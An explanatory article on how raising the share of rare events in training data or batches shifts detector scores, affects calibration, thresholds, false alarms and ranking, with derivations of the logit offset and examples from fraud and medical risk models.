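# How the mix of training batches affects calibration and false alarms in rare-event detectors

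## Rare events, training batches and false alarms: the basic ideas

A rare-event detector is a classifier that picks out a few unusual cases from many ordinary ones. Banks run them on card payments, hospitals on patient records, online platforms on posts, and AI developers on the text that passes through their models. The events can be very rare. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) uses a public set of 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 (0.172%) are fraudulent.

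Developers often train these detectors on a much richer mix, up to one fraud for every honest payment. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an algorithm that minimises overall error can ignore the rare class and still have a low error rate. A richer mix is meant to prevent this, but it has two effects that are easy to confuse. It raises all the detector's scores together, which a developer who knows the mix can reverse. It may also change what the detector learns, so that it ranks cases differently, and rescaling the finished scores cannot restore the original ranking.

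A detector might screen 100,000 cases a day, of which 100 contain the event (the positives) and 99,900 do not (the negatives). The base rate, called prevalence in medical papers, is the share of positives among the cases the detector screens in use, here 0.001. The positive fraction is the share of positives in the training data, and the developer can set it to a different value.

### Scores, thresholds and precision

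For each case, the detector computes a score between 0 and 1, intended to be the probability that the case is positive. Logistic regression and most neural networks first compute the score as log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, then convert it to a probability. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.001 has log-odds of about −6.9. Adding a constant to the log-odds of every case multiplies their odds by the same factor, which is why most of the mathematics of training mixes uses log-odds.

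The operating threshold is the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Three rates describe the detector's performance at a given threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall or sensitivity) is the share of positives that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that do. Precision is the share of alarms that are raised by positives.

Suppose the detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. It catches 90 of the day's 100 positives. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the 99,900 negatives, which is 999 false alarms. Of the 1,089 alarms, 90 are true, or about 8%.

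The general formula, which Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, also write out, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)},$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. It is easier to read as odds: the ratio of true to false alarms equals TPR/FPR times $\pi/(1-\pi)$. The detector contributes a factor of 90 and the world contributes a factor of 1/999. With the detector held fixed, precision depends entirely on where one uses it.

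| Base rate | Precision at TPR 90%, FPR 1% | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 90.9% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 11.1 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 111 |

A developer who tests this detector on a balanced test set will therefore measure a precision of 98.9% and may be surprised by the much lower precision in the first week of use. The formula also shows that improvement has to come mainly from a lower FPR. At a base rate of 0.001, cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision from 8.3% to 47%, while catching every positive would raise it only to 9.1%. Bulgakov and Turchin list the harms of false alarms as wasted effort, lost trust, and staff who start to overlook true alarms.

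Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly, is close to useless here. The example detector is right 99.0% of the time, but a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. Researchers therefore use composite measures, two of which are common in the literature. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. G-mean is the geometric mean of TPR and the share of negatives that raise no alarm. The two can differ greatly for the same detector. The example has a G-mean of 0.94 but an F1 of 0.15, because only F1 includes precision, which depends on the base rate.

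### Ranking

All of these numbers change with the threshold. A detector's ranking, the order in which it places the cases, shows whether it can tell positives from negatives at all. The usual summary of the ranking is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

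AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, a woman at extreme risk would be advised against advanced surgery, but the AUROC would not change. This property makes AUROC useful for studying training mixes. If a mix with more rare events only shifts the scores, AUROC stays the same, so a change in AUROC larger than chance is evidence that the detector has learned something different.

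Researchers disagree about whether AUROC is a good measure for rare events. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, calls it uninformative when events are extremely rare, because it is insensitive to the base rate and saturates near 1. Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling it misleading, though they agree that no AUROC value marks a model as useful. The saturation claim looks wrong as stated, because a quantity that does not depend on the base rate cannot rise towards 1 as the base rate falls. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, and at a base rate of 0.001 only those with an FPR of perhaps 1% or less are of practical use. Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ a great deal at those thresholds. Some researchers prefer PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against TPR. It puts more weight on the top of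 the ranking but changes with the base rate, so its values are not comparable between datasets with different base rates.

### Calibration

A detector is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if ten cases each have a score of 0.7 and seven turn out positive, the scores are calibrated on those ten (Lane, 2025, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*). A reliability diagram, or calibration curve, plots observed frequency against stated probability to show how far a detector is from perfect calibration.

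Two numbers summarise the departure on the log-odds scale. Let $\eta$ be the log-odds that the detector assigns to a case, and fit the model

$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = \alpha + \beta\,\eta$$

to fresh labelled cases. The calibration slope is the fitted $\beta$. A slope below 1 means that the stated probabilities are too extreme, too high for the riskiest cases and too low for the safest; a slope above 1 means that they are too timid. The calibration intercept is the value of $\alpha$ when one fixes $\beta$ at 1 and fits only the constant. A negative intercept means overestimation. An intercept of −2.3, for instance, means that on the odds scale the detector overstates the risk about tenfold.

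A model can rank patients well and still have a poor calibration intercept or slope. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 new patients, its AUROC of 0.91 and slope of 0.93 were good, but its intercept was 0.81, and there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Adding a constant to the scores would correct most of that error. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) discusses a coronary artery disease model that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 on new patients, which adding a constant would not have been enough to correct. Similarly, if a change in the training mix only shifts the scores by a constant, it affects the intercept but not the slope.

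The machine-learning literature more often reports expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the cases into bins by score, takes the gap between the mean score and the share of positives in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases per bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share of positives}_b - \text{mean score}_b\bigr|.$$

ECE can mislead when events are rare. It depends on the choice of bins, and, as *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) warns, a model can do well on binned measures of calibration by predicting the class frequencies. In the running example, a detector that gives every case a score of 0.001 has an ECE of zero and detects nothing. A detector that gives every case 0.01 overstates the risk tenfold, yet its ECE is only 0.009, which most readers would consider excellent. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score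 and the outcome (1 or 0), has a similar weakness. It is 0.00100 for the first detector and 0.00108 for the second. Readers who see a small ECE reported for rare events should therefore look for the intercept as well.

Measuring calibration also takes a lot of data. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a calibration curve. At a base rate of 0.001, a random sample would need about 200,000 labelled cases to include 200 with the event.

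### How developers build the training data

Neural networks learn from small groups of cases called batches, and the training program adjusts the network after each batch. A developer who wants more positives can change the dataset, how the program draws batches from it, or the weight of each case.

By default, the training program shuffles the training set and draws batches at random without replacement until it has used every example. *MoMBS* (2025) calls this random minibatch sampling. On average, each batch has the same fraction of positives as the training set, but the number varies by chance. If 0.1% of examples are positive and each batch has 1,000 examples, about 37% of batches have no positives, another 37% have exactly one, and the rest have two or more.

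Stratified batches at the natural rate remove this variation. *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications* (2025) proposes building each batch so that its distribution resembles that of the whole training set. In the running example, each batch of 1,000 would hold exactly one positive. The average share of positives stays the same, so there is no reason to expect the scores to shift. The batches must be large, however, because a batch of 100 would need a tenth of a positive to match the natural rate.

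The code for fixed-fraction batches above the natural rate looks similar, but its effect is quite different. It fills, say, half of every batch with positives, whatever their share in the data. One common version picks a class with equal chances, then picks a case from that class. Muttenthaler, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2023) call this batch balancing in *Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models*. The number of positives is then steady from batch to batch, but it is also 500 times the natural number. An experiment that compares such batches with a shuffled stream therefore changes both the steadiness and the number of positives, and cannot by itself show which of them made the difference.

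Other schemes change the training set before batching. Discarding negatives at random (undersampling) takes little computation but wastes data. Balancing one day's data from the running example would mean discarding 99,800 of the 99,900 negatives. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) attributes much of the harm at its most extreme imbalance, 70 negatives per positive, to this sharp drop in sample size. Repeating positives (oversampling) keeps every negative, but balancing the same data would take 999 copies of each positive, and *Tipping the Balance* (2026) notes that a model may overfit to the repeated cases.

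SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, is an attempt to avoid plain copies. It takes a positive $x_i$, picks one of its five nearest neighbours among the positives, $x_j$, and creates a new case at a random point on the line between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad \lambda \text{ uniform between 0 and 1.}$$

*SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) introduced the method of generating new positive examples this way, and Intharah and colleagues counted more than 34,000 works that cite it. The new examples are plausible guesses rather than observations. According to theoretical work that Intharah and colleagues review, the distribution of these examples does not in general match that of the real positives.

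Class weights leave the dataset unchanged and multiply the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, for every positive example. Weighting a positive by 999 gives the same total loss as including 999 copies of it, so on average class weighting has the same effect as oversampling, without the extra data.

| Scheme | Average share of positives | From batch to batch |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled stream | natural | varies by chance |
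| Stratified batches at the natural rate | natural | steady |
| Fixed-fraction batches above it | raised | steady |
| Discarding negatives, then shuffling | raised | varies by chance |
| Repeating positives, then shuffling | raised | varies by chance |
| SMOTE, then shuffling | raised, partly with invented cases | varies by chance |
| Class weights on a shuffled stream | natural in number, raised in weight | varies by chance |

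A developer can undo the effect on the scores more easily when sampling is label-only, meaning that a case's chance of entering training depends only on its label. Random undersampling and random repetition are both label-only. *Ranking Regularization for Critical Rare Classes* (2023) describes a scheme that is not, because it adds to every batch a buffer of the positives that the model scores lowest. The positives in training are then more numerous than in use and also harder than typical ones.

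### Two ways to set the threshold

A developer can set the threshold as a probability, for example by raising an alarm whenever the score exceeds 0.5. Alternatively, the developer can run the detector on cases known to be negative and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. Both methods give a single number on the same scale, and the choice between them may seem unimportant as long as the training mix stays the same.

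If the example detector is now trained on a balanced set, and the new mix only shifts the scores, the shift (the logit offset) multiplies the odds of every case by 999. A case with a true probability of 0.001 now gets a score of 0.5. Under the probability rule, every case that is even slightly more suspicious than average raises an alarm, and there could be tens of thousands of false alarms a day. Under the rule based on known negatives, the threshold rises with the scores, so the same cases raise alarms as before and the FPR is still 1%. The effect of balancing on false alarms therefore depends on how the threshold is set, which many papers do not mention.

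Unlike other thresholds, a probability threshold implies how many false alarms are acceptable for each event caught. A common choice for ADNEX is 10%, which, as Van Calster and colleagues explain, means that doctors accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer they treat. A threshold of 50% would treat a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad, which few people believe about fraud or cancer. But a threshold has this meaning only if the scores are calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues report a validation on two million British patients in which two models of cardiovascular risk had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At the same threshold of 20%, the calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the one that overestimated risk selected 206.

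A threshold set on known negatives is not affected by that kind of error. However, it does not provide a probability to weigh against the consequences of a decision, and predicting precision still requires the base rate. It also depends on few cases, since only ten of 1,000 known negatives lie above a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate.

Much published work doesn't deliberately apply either rule. Musayev points out that mainstream software libraries default to a threshold of 0.5, and that papers on the card-fraud data hardly ever report their threshold. That default can make a richer training mix look better than it is. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, tried several balancing methods with seven kinds of classifier on 73 datasets. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, balancing clearly raised the F1 of every kind. When they chose the threshold on held-out data,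 balancing still helped only two, a small neural network and a support vector machine whose threshold they could not adjust. In a benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, the benefit likewise depended on how performance was measured. Across 636 pairings of dataset and learner, SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% by G-mean but in only 49.7% by AUROC.

A richer mix can sometimes do more than move the threshold. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues compared SMOTE, combined with undersampling, with moving the threshold of a decision tree on one dataset, and SMOTE gave the better trade-off between TPR and FPR at every point. Musayev's figures for 45 tasks, 30 of them artificial, allow a similar comparison for four kinds of model. Choosing the threshold on held-out data raised F1 by 0.044 for logistic regression, but adding SMOTE cut that gain to 0.005. SMOTE also reduced the gain for both kinds of tree ensemble.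 For the small neural network, however, adding SMOTE increased the gain from 0.035 to 0.170, far more than a shift of the scores can explain.

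## What theory predicts when the positive fraction is raised

Under ideal conditions, raising the positive fraction in training adds the same constant to every log-odds score and has no other effect. This follows from Bayes' rule, but each assumption in the derivation can fail. Those failures explain how the scores of some detectors, such as the small neural network in Musayev's comparison, can change by more than a constant.

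### The logit offset

Take all the cases in use that have the same features $x$, and let $p$ be the share of them that are positive. Suppose the developer keeps each positive for training with probability $a_1$ and each negative with probability $a_0$, whatever its features. This is label-only sampling. Of the cases with features $x$, a share $a_1 p$ are positive and enter training, and a share $a_0(1-p)$ are negative and enter training. The probability that a training case with these features is positive is therefore

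$$p_s = \frac{a_1\,p}{a_1\,p + a_0\,(1-p)}.$$

Dividing by $1-p_s$ turns this into odds, and taking logs gives

$$\log\frac{p_s}{1-p_s} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{a_1}{a_0}.$$

The last term does not contain $x$, so it is the same for every case. The same calculation for the whole population, with base rate $\pi$ and positive fraction $q$, gives $\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{a_1}{a_0}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$. The constant, the logit offset, is therefore the log of the training odds divided by the odds in use:

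$$b = \log\frac{q/(1-q)}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive the log-odds shift $b$ in much the same way. A detector that fits its training data correctly outputs $p_s$, because $p_s is the true probability of a positive in that data. Analytic correction recovers the original probability $p$ by subtracting $b$ from each log-odds score.

In the running example the odds in use are 1/999. Balanced training has odds of 1, so the offset is ln 999, or about 6.9. Smaller increases also matter:

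| Positive fraction in training | Logit offset | Score for a true risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (natural) | 0 | 1% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 9% |
| 10% | 4.7 | 53% |
| 50% | 6.9 | 91% |

When the developer keeps every positive and discards negatives, $a_1 = 1$ and $a_0$ is the share of negatives kept, usually written $\beta$. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, give the correction for this case directly in probabilities:

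$$p = \frac{\beta p_s}{\beta p_s - p_s + 1}.$$

With $\beta = 1/999$, a score of 0.91 becomes 0.01 again. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) proved a general formula for any two base rates, which multiplies the score's odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. He suggests that a developer who doesn't yet know the base rate in deployment could train on a balanced set and put the base rate into the formula later.

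In a simulation, *Posterior Adaptation With New Priors* (2020) applies a classifier built for two equally common classes to 8,000 cases of one class and 2,000 of the other. Without correction, the classifier gets 15.9% of the cases wrong. Updating its probabilities to match the new mix reduces this to 11.2%, but errors on the smaller class rise from 319 to 756 because choosing the more likely class now favours the common one. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is.

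### Fixed-fraction batches as a reweighted loss

The same offset appears when the developer changes the batches and leaves the dataset alone. Let $L_1$ be the detector's average loss on positives and $L_0$ its average loss on negatives. A shuffled stream has an expected loss of $\pi L_1 + (1-\pi)L_0$. Batches with a fixed share $q$ of positives have an expected loss of

$$qL_1 + (1-q)L_0 = \pi\cdot\frac{q}{\pi}\,L_1 + (1-\pi)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-\pi}\,L_0.$$

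Training on batches with a positive fraction of $q$, when the base rate is $\pi$, minimises, on average, the natural loss with each positive weighted by $q/\pi$ and each negative by $(1-q)/(1-\pi)$. For half-and-half batches at a base rate of 0.001, the weights are 500 and about 0.5. For stratified batches at the natural rate, $q = \pi$ and both weights are 1, so the training objective is unchanged.

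To find the score that minimises the reweighted loss, fix $x$ and write $w_1$ and $w_0$ for the weights. With log loss, the usual choice for classifiers, the expected loss of a score $s$ is

$$-w_1\,p\log s - w_0\,(1-p)\log(1-s).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{w_1}{w_0}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$. The ratio $w_1/w_0$ is the training odds divided by the odds in deployment, so the offset is again $b$. For a given $q$, discarding negatives, repeating positives, weighting the classes and filling batches to a quota would all ideally produce the same scores.

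A developer can also build the correction into training by adding the known offset to each log-odds score before computing the loss, then leaving it out when the model is used. The score without the offset then estimates the true log-odds. For logistic regression, this is the same as subtracting the offset after training, as Fithian and Hastie note. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, extend the method to nonlinear models, including neural networks.

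### Two detectors that differ only in their training mix

Suppose each case has a single feature $x$, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and has mean 0 among negatives and 3 among positives. Of one million cases, 1,000 are positive. The log of the ratio of the positive density to the negative density is $3x - 4.5$. In balanced data, this is also the log-odds that a case is positive. At the natural rate, adding the log of the base-rate odds, −6.9, gives log-odds of $3x - 11.4$.

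Two perfect detectors, one trained on balanced data and one at the natural rate, both raise an alarm at a score of 0.5, where the log-odds is zero. The balanced detector reaches that score at $x = 1.5$. It catches 933 of the 1,000 positives but also raises false alarms on about 6.7% of negatives, or 66,700 cases. The natural-rate detector doesn't reach 0.5 until $x = 3.8$, so it raises only about 72 false alarms but catches just 211 positives.

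| Training mix | Alarm at a score of | Cut-off in $x$ | False alarms | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 1.5 | 66,700 | 933 |
| Natural | 0.5 | 3.8 | 72 | 211 |
| Balanced | 0.999 | 3.8 | 72 | 211 |
| Natural | 0.001 | 1.5 | 66,700 | 933 |

The lower half of the table shows that the difference in results comes entirely from the threshold. If the developers swap thresholds, each gets the other's results. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.983, and when their thresholds are set on known negatives for an FPR of 1%, both catch 750 positives with about 10,000 false alarms. A paper comparing them at a threshold of 0.5 could correctly report that balancing raised recall from 21% to 93%, or that it cut precision from 75% to 1.4%, but neither change would reflect a difference in what the detectors had learned.

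*Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with a detector for malignant lung nodules. Its training set had 357 malignant and 322 benign nodules, and it classified about 75% of them correctly, with similar error rates in both classes. At the natural cut-off of 0.5, almost one in four people in a mostly healthy population would have to return for further examination.

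Elkan worked out what such a cut-off implies about costs. Suppose a learning program always decides at a score of $t_0$, and the developer wants it to act at a true probability of $t$. The number of negatives should then be multiplied by

$$\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{1-t_0}{t_0}.$$

The factor is 1/9 when $t_0 = 0.5$ and the target is 10%, the threshold that doctors often use with ADNEX. Balancing the running example multiplies the negatives by 1/999, which corresponds to a target of 0.1%. A developer who balances the data and keeps the default threshold therefore treats a missed event as 999 times as bad as a false alarm, probably without meaning to.

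If a missed event is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold is a true probability of 1/101, which in the example gives about 11,700 false alarms and 768 detections. With each miss counted as 100 false alarms, the weighted total of errors is about 34,900. With a threshold of 0.5, the total is more than twice as high, at 73,400 for balanced training and 79,000 for natural training. Elkan advised training on the data as given and working out the decision from the probabilities and the relative harm of each error.

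He also doubted that rebalancing improves the detector itself. A naive Bayes classifier models each class separately, so changing the class frequencies alters only its estimate of the base rate. For decision trees, he found that class frequencies have little effect on how the tree grows, and none under one splitting rule. They matter more for pruning, which removes branches after the tree has grown. When positives are very rare, a common pruning method often cuts the tree back to a single node that labels everything negative.

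### How much the discarded negatives were worth

Epidemiologists have sampled by label for decades. In a case-control study they compare people who have a disease with people who do not, often in equal numbers, because measuring the predictors for a whole population would cost too much. Fithian and Hastie credit Anderson (1972) and Prentice and Pyke (1979) with showing that a logistic regression fitted to such a sample needs only a change of intercept to be valid for the population. Logistic regression models the log-odds as $\alpha + \beta'x$, where $\alpha$ is the intercept and $\beta$ (from here on) is the vector of slopes. The offset therefore changes only $\alpha$, and the slopes, which determine the ranking, need no correction.

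That result describes the model's limit with unlimited data. With limited data, discarding negatives may also make the slopes noisier. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proved that the variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of positives, not the total number of cases. In the paper's simulation, the mean squared error of the slope was about 0.06 with 20 positives among 1,000 cases, and about 0.007 with 160 positives among a million. The data grew a thousandfold, but the error fell only about ninefold, close to the eightfold drop expected from having eight times as many positives.

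Most negatives are therefore redundant, but one per positive may not be enough. Wang showed that discarding most negatives loses nothing in the limit, provided the rest still far outnumber the positives. Cutting them to the same order of magnitude as the positives raises the variance. In a second simulation, with about 400 positives among 100,000 cases, keeping one negative per positive clearly lost information. Keeping more than a tenth of the negatives, or more than about 25 per positive, was almost as good as keeping all of them.

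When the predictors carry almost no signal, Wang's formula implies that the variance grows by a factor of one plus the ratio of positives to negatives, so balancing doubles it. The loss can be much larger for a good detector. In the two-Gaussian example the true slope is 3. With 1,000 positives, the large-sample formulas give these standard errors:

| Training data | Standard error of the slope |
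|---|---|
| All cases, natural rate | 0.045 |
| All cases, weighted to balance | 0.11 |
| 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives | 0.15 |

The middle row is surprising because no data are missing. Balanced weights make the fit most sensitive to cases near $x = 1.5$, where there are few positives, so the estimate depends on a small part of the rare class. Wang shows more generally that repeating positives can increase the variance even though it keeps every negative. The added variance doesn't affect the ranking when there is one feature, since any positive slope gives the same order, but with many features, noise in the slopes disturbs the ranking. For a well-specified logistic regression, theory therefore predicts that balancing will leave the ranking the same or make it slightly worse.

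As negatives are added to a logistic regression, its slopes approach a limit. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, let the number of negatives grow while the positives stayed fixed. With one positive at $x = 1$ and negatives spread as N(0,1), the slope approaches 1: it is 1.57 with 10 negatives, 1.07 with 100 and 1.01 with 1,000. The intercept keeps falling, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in negatives. In this limit, the slopes depend on the positives only through their average. Owen tested this on data for 29,812 chemical compounds by replacing the 608 active ones with a single point at their average. The new scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with the old ones.

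This finding reveals a weakness of logistic regression on very rare events. If frauds come in two separate clusters, on different sides of the honest payments, they affect the fitted slopes almost only through the midpoint between the clusters. Owen suggests fitting a separate regression to each cluster. The limit exists only if the negatives surround the average positive and do not have very heavy tails. In one of his examples with heavy tails, the slope shrank to zero. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) extends the analysis to other losses. A family of losses shares the limit of logistic regression, but others lead to different slopes, so the effect of extreme rarity depends partly on the loss. *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (2022) adds a formula for the variance of the slopes near the limit, which can be used to compute confidence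 intervals.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues make the main theoretical argument that discarding negatives can improve the ranking. Undersampling stretches the differences between low probabilities and compresses those between high ones. In the running example, balancing stretches differences in true risk below about 3%. If the detector's errors stay about the same size, two low-risk cases are then less likely to change places. But the errors also grow, because there are fewer data. With $\beta$ again the share of negatives kept, the authors' condition for a net gain at true probability $p$ is

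$$\frac{\beta}{(p + \beta(1-p))^2} > \sqrt{\frac{\nu_s}{\nu}},$$

where $\nu_s$ and $\nu$ are the variances of the estimated probabilities with and without undersampling. In a simulation with 5% positives, 89% of test points met the condition when the classes were balanced. On those points the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities rose from 0.30 to 0.75.

The argument assumes that errors have the same typical size at every probability. That may be reasonable for a method that counts positives among similar cases, but it does not fit logistic regression, whose errors arise on the log-odds scale. With logistic regression, the shift stretches the errors exactly as much as the differences between cases, so the advantage disappears. In theory, then, raising the positive fraction may improve ranking, depending on the learning method.

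### Where the constant offset stops being enough

The derivation holds only if sampling depends on the label alone. Suppose frauds are equally common among domestic and foreign payments, and the developer keeps all frauds, one in 500 honest foreign payments and one in 5,000 honest domestic ones. The offset is 6.2 for foreign payments and 8.5 for domestic ones. A foreign payment with a true risk of 1% gets a score of 0.83, while a domestic one with a true risk of 0.2% gets 0.91. The riskier payment ranks lower, and correcting both scores by the same constant cannot restore the order. Le Folgoc and colleagues describe a common way for medical datasets to break the sampling requirement, in which clinical partners put together a balanced dataset by judgement and leave out trivial or ambiguous cases.

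Selection by features does no harm if the developer records the rates, because the derivation still holds with an offset $b(x)$ that varies from case to case. Fithian and Hastie use this in local case-control sampling. A rough first model gives each case a probability, and the program mostly keeps cases whose labels were unlikely under that model, such as negatives that look like positives. It then removes the known $b(x)$. If the final model is well specified and the first model is good, the variance is only twice that of a fit to the full data, even when the sample is a tiny part of it. Raising the acceptance rates fivefold reduces the excess variance to 20%. Wang and colleagues developed a similar method that samples only the negatives. They proved that correcting the log-odds is at least as efficient as weighting each case by the inverse of its sampling rate, and applied their method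 to more than 300 billion online advertising records.

Positives and negatives must also look the same in use as in training, though their proportions may differ. Elkan states this assumption. Suppose the negatives in the two-Gaussian example drift from N(0,1) to N(0.5,1) after deployment. The natural-rate detector, with its alarm threshold still at 0.5, now raises about 480 false alarms instead of 72. A case it scores at 0.5 has a true probability of about 14%. The correct log-odds is now $2.5x - 11.3$, so the detector's slope is wrong as well as its intercept. SMOTE breaks the assumption before deployment, because its synthetic positives are usually less spread out than the real ones.

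The model must be well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true log-odds. Fithian and Hastie use an invented disease to show that otherwise a coefficient can change sign when the class mix changes. Ten percent of people have a family history of the disease, and half of all people eat oatmeal. Oatmeal raises the log-odds of disease from −4 to −1 for people with a family history and lowers them from −5 to −10 for everyone else. A logistic regression without an interaction term must use one oatmeal coefficient for both groups. That coefficient is 1.4 (an odds ratio of about 4) when the model is fitted to the full population, but −0.83 (an odds ratio of about 0.44) when it is fitted to equal numbers of cases and controls. Oatmeal therefore appears harmful in the first fit and protective in the second, and correcting the intercept does not change either coefficient.

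The reversal occurs because logistic regression matches probabilities, not log-odds. It fits best where the predicted probability is near 0.5, since a change in log-odds there moves the probability most. In the full population, only people with a family history have appreciable risks, so they dominate the fit. In the balanced sample, everyone's probability is higher, and the larger group without a family history influences the fit much more. Each positive fraction therefore leads to a different model, however much data there is. *Surprise sampling* (2020) also warns of this. Weighting each sampled case by the inverse of its sampling rate recovers the full-population answer but increases the variance.

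Le Folgoc and colleagues think it is misguided to correct only the predictions when the training set is biased, because a model trained at the wrong prevalence is likely to learn wrong associations. They instead change the training loss so that it credits the model only for how much better it predicts each label from the features than from its own estimate of the base rate. Their worry applies to misspecified models, but not to well-specified ones with enough data, whose slopes are right whatever the mix. Even for a misspecified model, the natural rate is not necessarily the best mix. Balancing moves the region of closest fit from cases with a true risk near 50% to cases with a true risk near the base rate. If the developer wants alarms at a true risk of 0.5%, a model that fits well there may be more useful than one that fits well at 50%. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect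 that raising the positive fraction can improve a simple detector.

Training must also use a proper loss, one whose expected value is lowest when the score equals the true probability. Log loss and squared error are proper and give the same offset. Absolute error is improper because, if the true probability is $p$, the expected error of a score $s$ is $p + s(1-2p)$, which is lowest at $s = 0$ when $p$ is below 0.5 and at $s = 1$ when $p$ is above 0.5. After balancing, a detector trained with absolute error gives a score of 1 to every case with a true risk above 0.1% and a score of 0 to the rest. The log-odds of these scores are infinite, so subtracting 6.9 changes nothing, and a risk of 1% gets the same score as a risk of 90%.

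Lastly, there must be enough data for the classes to overlap. Suppose a training set has five positives drawn from N(3,1) and 4,995 negatives drawn from N(0,1). On average, the highest negative lies at about 3.7 and the lowest positive at about 1.8, so the classes almost certainly overlap and logistic regression has a finite best-fitting slope. If the developer discards all but five negatives, the highest remaining one lies at about 1.2 on average. A single cut-off then usually separates the classes perfectly, which makes the best-fitting slope infinite. Neural networks that fit their training data perfectly face a similar problem. Even when the classes overlap, having few positives can bias the estimates. Wang notes that King and Zeng (2001) worked on correcting such biases in the coefficients and probabilities of rare-event logistic regression. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) found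 in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* that correcting for the changed positive fraction is also unreliable for random forests.

### Learned recalibration

A developer can estimate the correction instead of calculating it. In learned recalibration, the developer runs the finished detector on labelled cases that were not in its training set and that have the same base rate as in use, then fits a small function from scores to probabilities. The simplest version fits only a constant, which is added to the log-odds. Under ideal conditions this constant is close to $-b$, but the developer does not need to know the sampling rates to find it. A more flexible version fits the model used to estimate the calibration slope and takes its output, $\alpha + \beta\,\eta$, as the corrected log-odds, where $\eta$ is the detector's own log-odds score.

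The slope matters when negatives drift to N(0.5,1), because the correct log-odds are then $-1.8 + 0.83\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is the detector's score. Fitting an intercept and a slope corrects that detector completely, while analytic correction cannot help because the base rate has not changed. Phelps and colleagues recommend beta calibration for trees trained on undersampled data. It fits separate coefficients to $\log s$ and $\log(1-s)$, so it can correct high and low scores by different amounts. More flexible methods can fit any increasing curve, but they need more data.

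The number of positives again limits accuracy. With 100 positives, or about 100,000 labelled cases in the running example, the standard error of a fitted constant is at least about 0.1, so the odds are uncertain by about 20% either way. Analytic correction needs no new labels, but it does need either the base rate, which may itself have to be estimated, or the sampling rates together with training data drawn from the same population. A developer with a modest labelled sample can use both methods and compare them. If the fitted slope is far from 1, or the fitted constant is far from $-b$, at least one of the conditions has failed.

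But recalibrating with an increasing function of the score cannot change the order of the cases. In the example with domestic and foreign payments, recalibration can make a score of 0.85 correct on average over all payments with that score. The corrected score would still be too low for the foreign payments and too high for the domestic ones, and the case with a 0.2% risk would still rank above the one with a 1% risk. To fix this, the developer has to include the missing feature in the recalibration or retrain the detector.

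## Resampling in medical risk models: simulations and patient data

Doctors often act on a predicted probability, so an uncorrected logit offset can change who has an operation. Yang (2022) found that developers of prediction models for electronic health records increasingly used resampling between 2009 and 2019, while studies of its effect contradicted one another. The question is still open, and *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models*, a review protocol, proposes to pool results from 2009 to 2024 to find out whether such methods help.

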